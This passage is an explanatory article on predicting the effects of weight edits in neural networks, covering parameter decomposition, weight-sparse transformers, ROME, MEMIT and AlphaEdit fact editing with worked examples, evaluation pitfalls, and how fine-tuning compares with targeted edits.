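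There may not be one correct list of pieces. The network seems to determine how many there are, since in one experiment the number VPD used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available was increased eightfold. But runs with different random seeds found different pieces. Matching each piece with the closest one from another run gave an average cosine similarity of 0.28, where 1 means the same direction and untrained pieces scored 0.01. Bushnaq and colleagues think that many different decompositions may be equally faithful. If so, two researchers could make different but correct forecasts about which parts can be removed.

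None of this directly predicts the effect of deleting a single weight. One piece of a feed-forward matrix in this model can cover all 2.4 million of the matrix's weights. Deleting one weight removes a small part of every piece with a nonzero entry in that position, whereas the scores apply only to removing whole pieces.

### Training a network with few weights

It may be easier to build a network with separable parts than to find such parts afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights must be zero. About one in 1,000 weights is nonzero, according to DAIR.AI's summary. Each neuron connects to only a few positions in the residual stream, so it is less likely to take part in unrelated tasks.

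Gao and colleagues isolated a circuit for a simple task by training a mask that removed as much of the network as possible while keeping performance on that task. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from dense models (models without the restriction) with similar loss on ordinary text. The circuits could do the tasks without the rest of the network, and ablating them while leaving the rest intact severely damaged performance. In a post announcing the work, Gao adds that a circuit applies across a task's inputs, so researchers don't have to work it out again for each prompt.

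*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether a weight has one describable role across the full range of training text, not just within one task. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models passed, a far larger share than in dense models, including Pythia-70M. The description of a weight that passes could provide a first guess at which texts an edit would affect. The guess would still need testing, because a weight with a clear role may still have backups elsewhere in the network.

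According to Turner and colleagues' summary of the results, making the weights sparser improves interpretability but reduces capability, although larger models get a better trade-off. The approach also requires training a new model, so it doesn't directly explain an existing one. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations. A forecast made in the sparse model would then depend on the bridges as well as on the circuit.

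Limiting activity instead of weights may require fewer resources. In Korznikov and colleagues' transformer, a layer would need to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss when the limit drops from 64 active neurons to 8, according to a curve fitted to 35 small models. The circuits were also small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons alone gave "eat" 95% of its original probability. Removing those 11 cut the probability to a fifth of the original, so other neurons could still supply some of the answer. Multiplying the activation of a neuron associated with hunger by −5 made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely, as the neuron's description would suggest.

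Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced Gao and colleagues' main results but questioned whether the circuits show how the full model works. Because the search for a circuit rewards small size and good performance on the task, it can find a set of parts that does the task differently from the full model. Drori found that parts could have different functions in the circuit than in the original model. The circuit could also behave very differently from the model on inputs only slightly unlike those used to find it.

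The ablation results still hold despite this objection. If removing a circuit from the full model destroys performance on a task, that performance depended on something in the circuit. But the explanation of how the circuit works may be wrong for the full model, and predictions about other inputs depend on that explanation. Someone who plans to remove a part should therefore test the explanation in the full model, on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

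### A turn away from complete explanations

Some laboratories that led this research now put less emphasis on explaining whole networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now focuses more on safety research that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

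Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Investigators also need to know what was happening inside a model when it did something harmful, such as attacking a real computer system. This work can succeed with a partial account of a model, but predicting the effect of an arbitrary edit requires an account much closer to complete. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has about a hundredth as many weights as Llama-7B.

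## Editing one stored fact and what else changes

Predicting the effects of an edit may not require a complete account of the network if the edit has one narrow purpose. The most closely studied edits of this kind change a single fact. Researchers change a language model's weights so that it completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle", and then check what else has changed. Anyone making such an edit relies on three predictions: the model will give the new answer, its answers to questions that depend on the fact will change to match, and everything unrelated will stay the same. An edit can succeed on one of these and fail on the others.

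### A layer as a store of keys and values

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME changes one matrix, the down projection W of a single feed-forward block. They treat W as a memory. Its input, a list of numbers k, is a key, and its output Wk is the value stored under that key. When the model processes the last token of "Space Needle", the key should identify the subject, and the value should carry the model's stored information about it, including the city.

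ROME makes an edit in three steps.

1. Find the key k\*. Run the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts, and average the numbers that enter W at the name's last token.
2. Find a new value v\*. With the weights fixed, use gradient descent to find an output for the block that makes the model predict the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original.
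3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The last step is a constrained least-squares problem. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already handles, and the columns of V their values. ROME looks for the matrix Ŵ that minimises ‖ŴK − V‖² while requiring Ŵk\* = v\*. Meng and colleagues assume that W is already the best fit without this requirement, which means that WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. Adding the requirement with a Lagrange multiplier Λ, as in Optimal Brain Surgeon, gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting one equation from the other and solving for Λ gives

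Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The change has rank one, like the pieces in VPD. Nobody can list every key, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

For this one layer, the formula predicts the effect on any other key k exactly. The output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The edit therefore changes the layer's output for every key by some multiple of the same vector. The multiple is 1 for k\* and 0 for any key that has no overlap with k\*, as measured through C⁻¹. ROME minimizes the total squared change over the sampled keys, but it doesn't keep the output for any particular overlapping key fixed. It also doesn't limit how the change affects later layers.

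### A memory with two numbers

Suppose that keys and values have two numbers each, C is the identity matrix and W copies its input. The first output number supports the answer "Seattle" and the second supports "Paris". To move the Space Needle to Paris, the edit must change W's output for the Space Needle's key, k\*, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a change of (−1, 1). Since k\* is (1, 0), the update alters only the first column of W, and the rows of W become (0, 0) and (1, 1).

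| Landmark | Key | Output before | Output after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Paris |
| Eiffel Tower | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Paris |
| Another landmark in Seattle | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0, 1.4 | Paris |

When the edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, the Eiffel Tower's output stays the same because its key is at right angles to the Space Needle's. The other Seattle landmark's key has an overlap of 0.8 with the Space Needle's, so it receives 80% of the change, and the model places that landmark in Paris too.

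In a real layer, C also affects the result. Suppose ordinary text uses the first entry of the keys more heavily, so that C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and the edited fact has the key (1, 1). A key of (1, 0) then receives 20% of the change and a key of (0, 1) receives 80%, whereas without C each would receive half. ROME therefore puts most of the change on the entry that ordinary text uses less.

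### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended the approach to many facts at once with a method called MEMIT, which spreads the update over several layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show how MEMIT relates to its relatives by writing one objective for all of them:

λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

K₁ and V₁ hold the new facts, K₀ and V₀ hold the associations to preserve, and Δ is the change to the weights. MEMIT balances the two terms. Raising λ₁ without limit makes the layer store the new facts exactly, as ROME does. Raising λ₂ without limit leads to the method in *AlphaEdit* (2024), which allows only changes that have no effect on the preserved keys.

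AlphaEdit does this by multiplying the update by a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0, so that (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀. In the two-number memory, protecting the Eiffel Tower means that only the first column of W can change. Protecting the other Seattle landmark as well makes any edit impossible, because the two keys together span every direction. A real layer has far more directions, but the method still works only if the preserved keys have almost no component along some of them. The guarantee also applies only to the keys in the sample.

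### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored activations from the original run to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, they found an important site in the middle layers at the subject's last token. Restoring MLP outputs there raised the right answer's probability by an average of up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention. On average, ROME's edits also carried over best to reworded prompts when applied around those layers.

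Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this agreement holds for individual facts. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect in each layer and ran ROME separately at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should score higher at layers with larger tracing effects.

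Larger tracing effects did not go with higher edit scores. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because there was little variation for tracing to explain. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so poor results at that layer probably account for much of the 94.7%. But the conclusion also held where edits succeeded less uniformly, when Hase and colleagues repeated the test with MEMIT and fine-tuning, and on tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

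Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers have added to the residual stream. Many layers could store a fact, even if only some do. A successful edit would then be weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about edits to a model's internal representations. In their example, the best edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model.

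Later work gives some support for using tracing as a rough guide to where to edit. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Tracing again identified early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, and edits worked best at that token. The best layers to edit only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits on them.

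The layer that tracing identifies for a fact can change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced three prompts in GPT-2 XL about the Eiffel Tower's location and got layers 16, 12 and 20. They examined only a few facts, but this variation would help explain why tracing is a poor guide to the best layer for editing a given fact.

### The target answer

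In the original tests of ROME, Meng and colleagues used CounterFact, a collection of false statements to insert into a model. In GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new answer more probable than the old one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of reworded ones.

Making one answer more probable than another is easier than making the model write that answer. Many later tests use "teacher forcing". As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester appends the correct answer to the question and runs the model once to get a prediction for every answer token. Each prediction is based on the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have written something else, so one mistake can't lead to others.

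Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such tests overstate the methods' success. They collected 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering datasets and edited models to correct their wrong answers, starting again from the original model each time. When the models answered freely, six methods averaged 38.5% success on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% on the usual tests. To find the cause, they changed one feature of the test at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above.

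| Change to the test | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| None: teacher forcing, scored by share of matching tokens | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| The model writes its own tokens, up to the correct answer's length | 96.7% | 92.9% |
| Another language model judges the whole answer | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| The edited model decides when to stop | 47.8% | 46.1% |

Most of the fall comes from the last change. The edited models often wrote the right answer and then kept writing. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times, and another named the right person and added irrelevant information about her. Including task instructions in the prompt raised the final scores only to 55.6% for ROME and 52.9% for MEMIT. These outputs are failures for anyone who needs usable answers, but the target words usually did appear in them. The calculation of v\* fits the target answer and doesn't control what the model writes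 after it.

Answer length also matters. When split into tokens by one diffusion model that Park and Jo tested, about 98% of CounterFact's answers are a single token, so the benchmark can hide failures on longer ones. Their diffusion models got much worse as answers grew longer, while comparable left-to-right models declined far less. Park and Jo had calculated v\* with every answer token masked, but a diffusion model fills in some tokens before others, so it also processes partly filled answers, which the calculation didn't cover. Including them restored much of the performance.

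### The implications

Editing a fact changes it in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* makes the same point about "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook".

This follows from the update formula, because the edit has its full effect only when a key like k\* reaches the edited layer, normally when the text names the subject. A question about Seattle's landmarks produces different keys, and ROME is designed to preserve their values along with all others. The low overlap between these keys and k\* therefore keeps related facts from changing when they should, just as low overlap protects unrelated facts.

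After an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, GPT-2 writes about the tower as if it stood there. But when a prompt about Rome doesn't name the tower, GPT-2 writes about the Colosseum instead, and other prompts still lead it to place the tower in Paris.

When the prompt does name the subject, an edit can change related claims too. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that he worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. These claims fit the new fact, but nobody specified them, and the formula could not have predicted them. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will produce plausible claims that are likely to be false.

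An edited model may also arrive at its answer differently from the original. Benz and colleagues followed the prompt "Elon Musk was born in" through GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. In the original model, a token related to South Africa first appeared among the ten most likely at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 to change the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the most likely token by layer 24. They take this as a sign that the edit did not update the model's knowledge of Musk's birthplace as intended. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that the edit mainly pushes the model towards a word.

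Implications are also harder to test than the target answer, because someone has to decide what should follow from the edit. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place it in Italy, but it is less clear whether the model should say that Gustave Eiffel worked there. Researchers usually test implications with questions that combine the new fact with another one. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) includes such questions, along with tests in which the model writes freely. Yang and colleagues did not test implications, so their 38.5% covers only the target answers.

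### Unrelated behaviour after one edit

Side effects are most likely on similar subjects, as with the second Seattle landmark in the example. CounterFact therefore includes prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is still correct. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer on 78.1% of these prompts before editing and 75.4% after a ROME edit. For GPT-J, the figure fell from 83.0% to 78.9%.

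*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) found no noticeable correlation between how well an editing method changes the target answer and how well it preserves other facts. How well other facts were preserved also depended heavily on the model. One fine-tuning method scored about 60% for preserving unrelated knowledge after edits to business facts in Llama2-7B, but almost zero after edits in the same subject area in Mistral-7B.

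The measured size of the side effects also depends on the test. Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, note that many tests compare accuracy before and after editing on questions where accuracy is below 30%. These tests miss changes from one wrong answer to another, so they check whether the response stays the same instead. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) reports that methods with good scores on the usual benchmarks show clear limitations on a broader test of nearby knowledge.

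Similar side effects occur in image models. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found in *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks* that edits tended to make classifiers less accurate on corrupted or unusual images. Methods that changed only a small fraction of the weights could preserve more of this accuracy.

A single edit occasionally breaks a language model. Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica", and perplexity rose 50-fold. Earlier researchers had found that this happens when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt. Two other edits did not cause this damage. The prompt for one began with "Sri Lanka", which is more than one token, and the prompt for the other had "Germany" in the middle.

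Signs of this kind of collapse can be calculated from ROME's update formula before running the edited model. ROME divides the change by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, so an unusually small denominator produces a very large update. For the edit about China, both the denominator and the size of the update were about 1,000 times outside their normal ranges. ROME's original code also handled keys inconsistently, so Yang and colleagues used a corrected version.

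### Many edits

Repeated edits interfere with one another. In the two-number memory, suppose someone notices that the other Seattle landmark is now placed in Paris and uses ROME again to restore its output to (0.8, 0.6). This changes the Space Needle's output to (0.64, 0.36), which places it in Seattle again. Solving for both facts together gets both right, but it changes the Eiffel Tower's output to (1.33, −0.33), which places it in Seattle. A memory with two-number keys can hold only two independent facts exactly. Real layers can hold many more, but their keys still overlap.

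The same interference appears in real models. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes editing GPT-J one fact at a time with ROME and MEMIT. With both methods, scores on neighbouring facts fell continuously as edits accumulated. The model also lost facts from earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

The results are much worse when models generate their answers freely. After 1,000 edits in a row, Yang and colleagues' models answered 0.1% of the edited questions correctly with ROME and at most 0.2% with MEMIT. MEMIT did best when it inserted all 1,000 facts at once, but still scored below 30%.

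The damage from sequential edits depends partly on the model. *ALOE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested sequences of up to 1,301 edits. ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their success on CounterFact in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both still worked in Qwen3-8B, but ROME scored at most 0.20 out of 1 there for leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

Liu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way the updates accumulate. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 edits made one at a time, while inserting 10,000 facts in one batch still worked. The researchers derived a sequential rule that gives the same weights as solving for all the edits so far in one batch. The rule stores a running sum of the keys' products, which stays the same size however many edits are made.

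They also proved limits on how large the edited weight matrix can become after t edits. The limit grows in proportion to t if each update ignores earlier edits, and with the logarithm of t if each update protects the earlier keys. With the new rule, it stays constant. The proof assumes that the keys and required changes stay bounded, but they may not when a model is close to collapse. The exact match with batch editing can also fail when edits in one layer alter the keys of the next.

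Even with a limit on the size of the weights, an edit can ruin a model. Zeroing one super weight in Llama-7B does so while slightly reducing the norm of the weight matrix. In the experiments, however, models lost abilities as their weights grew. With the version of MEMIT that protects earlier keys, the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as accuracy on a language test fell.

The new rule did better, but its results differ widely between measures. The table shows them for Qwen3-8B on CounterFact.

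| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| New answer to the edited prompt | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| New answer to a reworded prompt | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Original answer to unrelated prompts | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 72.5% | 70.5% |

Liu and colleagues describe performance as high on all three editing measures, but that description fits only the first row. The low score on unrelated prompts may not be entirely due to the edits. Park and Jo warn that a similar measure in their own tests also depends on whether the model already knew the neighbouring facts. The stable MMLU score is good evidence that the model did not collapse, but it doesn't show that the edits left nearby facts unchanged. About half of the reworded prompts still failed to produce the new answer.

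## How training guided by a loss differs from a targeted edit

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, can change nearly every weight in a language model and leave it working well, but a targeted edit to one matrix sometimes breaks the model. Fine-tuning doesn't require anyone to predict its full effect in advance, because training changes the weights in small steps and measures the loss again after each one.

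### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, each by a small multiple of its own slope:

δ = −ηg,

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Putting this change into the Taylor expansion gives

L(θ − ηg) − L(θ) = −η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg + R.

The first term is the change in loss predicted from the slopes, and it is negative unless every slope is zero. The second term contains the curvature and all the pairwise interactions. Dividing η by 10 divides the first term by 10 but the second by 100, so a small enough step lowers the loss even though calculating the step ignores every interaction.

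The weight changes in a training step still interact, but the next step begins by running the changed network and computing new slopes of the loss, which reflect those interactions. In practice, each step uses only a small sample of the data, so it may raise the loss on the rest. Later steps use other samples and can correct this.

An ablation has neither of these protections. It sets a weight to zero, however large the weight is, and no second step follows. A prediction of its effect therefore has to be accurate over the whole change and include the interactions from the start.

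### Deleting a weight with and without further training

CANCELLATION computes y = 1 + a + b, with a = 5, b = −5 and a loss of (y − 1)². Deleting a by setting it to zero gives an output of −4 and a loss of 25. If gradient descent then adjusts b while a stays at zero, the slope of the loss with respect to b is 2b, so each step with a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks b by a fifth.

| Steps taken | b | Output | Loss | Predicted fall at next step | Actual fall at next step |
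|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −4 | 25 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | −4 | −3 | 16 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | −3.2 | −2.2 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 10 | −0.54 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20 | −0.06 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Every prediction is about 11% too high, but the errors don't accumulate, because each step starts from the network's actual output. Using the first slope for the whole repair would be much less accurate. At the start, the loss falls by 10 for each unit that b rises, so at that rate a rise of 2.5 would remove the entire loss of 25, but it actually leaves a loss of 6.25.

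Small steps are essential here because a learning rate of 1.1 would multiply b by −1.2 and increase the loss by 44% at each step.

The result also depends on which weights training can change. If it can change a as well as b, both weights rise together until a = 2.5 and b = −2.5. The loss is then zero, but a has regained half the value it had before it was deleted. No term in the loss favours keeping a at zero, so anyone who wants a to stay deleted has to hold it at zero during training.

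### What the loss does not measure

Training corrects only errors that raise the loss on the training data. In the version of BACKUP that multiplies both weights by the input, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − ux − vx), deleting u doesn't change the output at x = 1 but lowers the output at x = 0.5 from 1 to 0.5. If every training example has x = 1, the loss after the deletion is zero, so gradient descent doesn't correct the error at x = 0.5. With added examples at x = 0.5, gradient descent would raise v from 1 to 2, and both outputs would be 1.

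Fine-tuning can also undo earlier edits when its loss doesn't measure whether they survive. For example, a company might correct some facts in a model and then fine-tune it for customer service, with a loss that doesn't test those facts. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that models forget edited facts much more easily during fine-tuning than facts they learned in pretraining. Freezing the layers that held the edits helped preserve them.

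*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning usually made edits less successful, with four exceptions. In one, fine-tuning GPT2-XL on unrelated data after 1,000 MEMIT edits raised their success by 3.37 percentage points. AlphaEdit writes new facts only along directions that preserved facts don't use. The paper suggests that fine-tuning can weaken these edits because those directions have little effect on the model's other outputs, so later training can overwrite them with almost no increase in loss.

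### A hand edit compared with LoRA

Bushnaq and colleagues compared a targeted edit with training on the same task. They wanted their small language model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, by predicting "o" after the opening characters. Changing how the model treats every colon would not work, since most colons don't begin an emoticon.

Using their decomposition method, VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues found six rank-one pieces in one feed-forward matrix that were active on the first characters of emoticons and hardly anywhere else. They kept the direction that one of these pieces reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the logit of "o". They tried several strengths for the new direction.

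For comparison, the same matrix was also trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product BA to it, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. Training adjusts only B and A. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, LoRA trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million.

Each training example contained a place where the chosen piece mattered, along with the 20 tokens before it and the 20 after. The loss rewarded predicting "o" at that place and penalised any change in the model's predictions for the other 40 tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues then measured unwanted changes on the tokens surrounding new emoticons and on ordinary tokens from the whole dataset.

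| Training examples for LoRA | Fewer side effects near emoticons | Fewer side effects in text at large |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA | Hand edit |
| 947 | LoRA | LoRA |

With 10 examples, training did better than the targeted edit on the kind of text its loss had measured, but worse on other text. The 947 examples also came from text near emoticons, but they were varied enough that the restraint carried over to the rest of the dataset.

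Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a behaviour that seemed to have its own small group of pieces. But the hand edit was the first technique they tried, and the layer after the edited one may have caused some of its side effects. LoRA also had some help, because they used the decomposition's scores to select its training examples. Someone without a decomposition would have had to find suitable emoticons another way. The hand edit needed no examples with the desired answer, and Bushnaq and colleagues think such edits are most promising where labelled examples are hard to get or where people need to understand what an edit does.

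### Fine-tuning as a way to edit facts

Researchers who edit facts in models long treated fine-tuning as a weak method that overfits and causes forgetting. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, attribute these problems to how earlier studies ran it. Those studies trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next and never went back. While the model learned the second fact, the loss did not penalize forgetting the first.

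Yang and colleagues tested this by teaching Llama-3-8B 1,000 facts in five groups of 200. When they trained on one fact at a time, the model ended up answering 51% of the first group correctly and 96% of the last, with the other groups in between. When they went through the whole list repeatedly, as ordinary training does, every group reached 97–99%.

Updating the weights after each fact still damaged the model, lowering its average score on five general tests from about 57% to 39.3%. Averaging the gradients over several facts before each update prevented much of this damage, probably because the peculiarities of individual facts partly cancelled out.

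To decide which weights to train, Yang and colleagues also tried 160 places in Llama-3-8B, five in each of its 32 layers. The model could learn the new answers at nearly all of them, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that a successful edit is poor evidence that a fact was stored in the edited layer. The places differed in how well the answers carried over to reworded questions and in how much of its general ability the model kept. Yang and colleagues used these measurements to choose the best place and called the method LocFT-BF.

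The table compares it with two of the methods that calculate an update by formula, after 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. ZsRE is a set of factual questions, and the models wrote their answers freely.

| Facts | Method | Edited questions right | Reworded questions right | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% |
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
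| ZsRE | LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% |
| CounterFact | MEMIT | 71.9% | 48.5% | 19.3% |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 94.3% | 39.9% | 54.1% |
| CounterFact | LocFT-BF | 99.7% | 33.2% | 57.1% |

Fine-tuning also remained effective at a larger scale. After 100,000 edits, Qwen2.5-72B answered 99.8% of the edited questions and 57.6% of the reworded ones correctly, and its average score on general tests fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

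Part of this advantage comes from training on the facts together. LocFT-BF trains on every fact many times, while the competing methods inserted the facts in sequence, and MEMIT does much better when it can insert them all in one batch. If new facts arrive one by one, Yang and colleagues propose adding each to the list and fine-tuning again, which is practical because an edit takes less than a second.

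Fine-tuning did less well on reworded CounterFact prompts, which put irrelevant text before the question. MEMIT and AlphaEdit account for such text when calculating their updates. Adding similar text to the training data made LocFT-BF outperform both, so the weakness came from a gap in that data. The main comparison also has a gap, because none of its measures tests whether facts about similar subjects stayed the same.

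### How many weights fine-tuning changes

A targeted edit may change a few thousand weights. Some counts suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding better answers, also leaves most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after such training and found that 68.5–96% of the weights stayed the same. Only 6–15% stayed the same after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers.

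These figures depend on how unchanged weights are counted. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) calls a fixed threshold unreliable, because the models store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format whose spacing between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. In a count that allows for this, 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged, but its range is wider.

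Rounding also hides most weight changes. During training, software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights alongside the rounded one. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked both copies of a 30-billion-weight model during reinforcement learning. A typical update changed about 99.5% of the precise weights but only 0.6% of the rounded ones, which were stored in BF16. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that BF16 cannot register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.5, that is about 0.002. The precise copy keeps these small changes, and they can add up over many steps until the rounded weight changes too.

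So nearly every weight moves a little at each step. Even the 0.6% whose change is visible is about 180 million weights, and Hu and colleagues found them spread across almost all of the model's matrices.

Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models performed at least as well as the originals, and more than 90% of their weights matched. This doesn't predict an edit, because the full training had to finish before anyone knew which weights to freeze. There was some regularity that a prediction could use, though, since two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

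### Edits that include some training

Many practical methods combine a designed change with feedback from a loss. ROME first uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model give the new answer, then uses a formula to write that vector into a weight matrix. It does not test the edit's effects on other subjects, which depend on how well the formula's assumptions hold. GPT-6 Astra's trial-and-error edits also relied on feedback, but from test scores instead of gradients.

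Pruning followed by retraining starts with the designed change. A score determines which weights to delete, and gradient descent then adjusts the rest while the deleted ones stay at zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates the result of that adjustment in a single step, which is why it predicted a repair for CHAIN that doesn't exist. Retraining can't repair CHAIN either, but the failure is obvious because the measured loss stays at 1.

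In a small experiment on OLMo-1B, a short training run repaired most of the damage caused by removing one weight. An independent researcher, using a laptop without a graphics processor, zeroed one of the model's super weights. Perplexity on a sample of WikiText-2 rose from 17.4 to 2,884, and the model wrote that Tokyo "is in the ocean". The researcher then froze all the weights and trained one list of numbers to add to the damaged row, using the intact model's output probabilities as the target. After 400 steps, perplexity had fallen to 25.2, and the model placed Tokyo in Japan.

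The write-up describes this as a recovery of about 93%, measured by the loss. Perplexity was still 45% higher than in the intact model. Both the training and the test used WikiText-2, so the experiment doesn't show how well the repair works on other kinds of text.

Gradient descent could have put the missing weight back, since the trainable list included its position, but it spread the repair over many entries instead. The added list was nearly three times as large as the original row and pointed in a very different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.13. Keeping only its 16 largest entries made the model much worse. CANCELLATION shows on a small scale why this can happen, because there too all combinations of weights that give the right output have the same loss. A forecast that retraining will restore a behaviour may therefore be right even if the forecaster can't predict which weights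 will restore it.

### Could an AI learn to predict weight edits?

In online debates about self-improving AI, some people argue that a model could learn to predict the results of weight edits, just as other models learned to predict how proteins fold, and might then write new abilities directly into a network. Sceptics reply that nobody can know the right updates without computing the gradients or doing something equivalent. That computation needs the value of the objective on particular inputs, and they consider it fanciful to predict updates without such feedback.

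Defenders of the idea answer that predicting a protein's shape without simulating its physics once seemed just as fanciful. They also point out that people already steer networks by hand, although in their example, a maze-solving agent, people added a vector to activations rather than editing weights. Others accept that learned prediction is possible but doubt it would be worth the effort, since fine-tuning already produces the desired behaviour and tends to improve with more computing power.

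The protein comparison answers part of the sceptics' objection. Protein models got their feedback in training, from structures that scientists had already measured, and don't need it for each new protein. A predictor of weight edits could learn the same way, from many edits with measured effects. It would not have to reproduce the gradients exactly if it could find another change that works.

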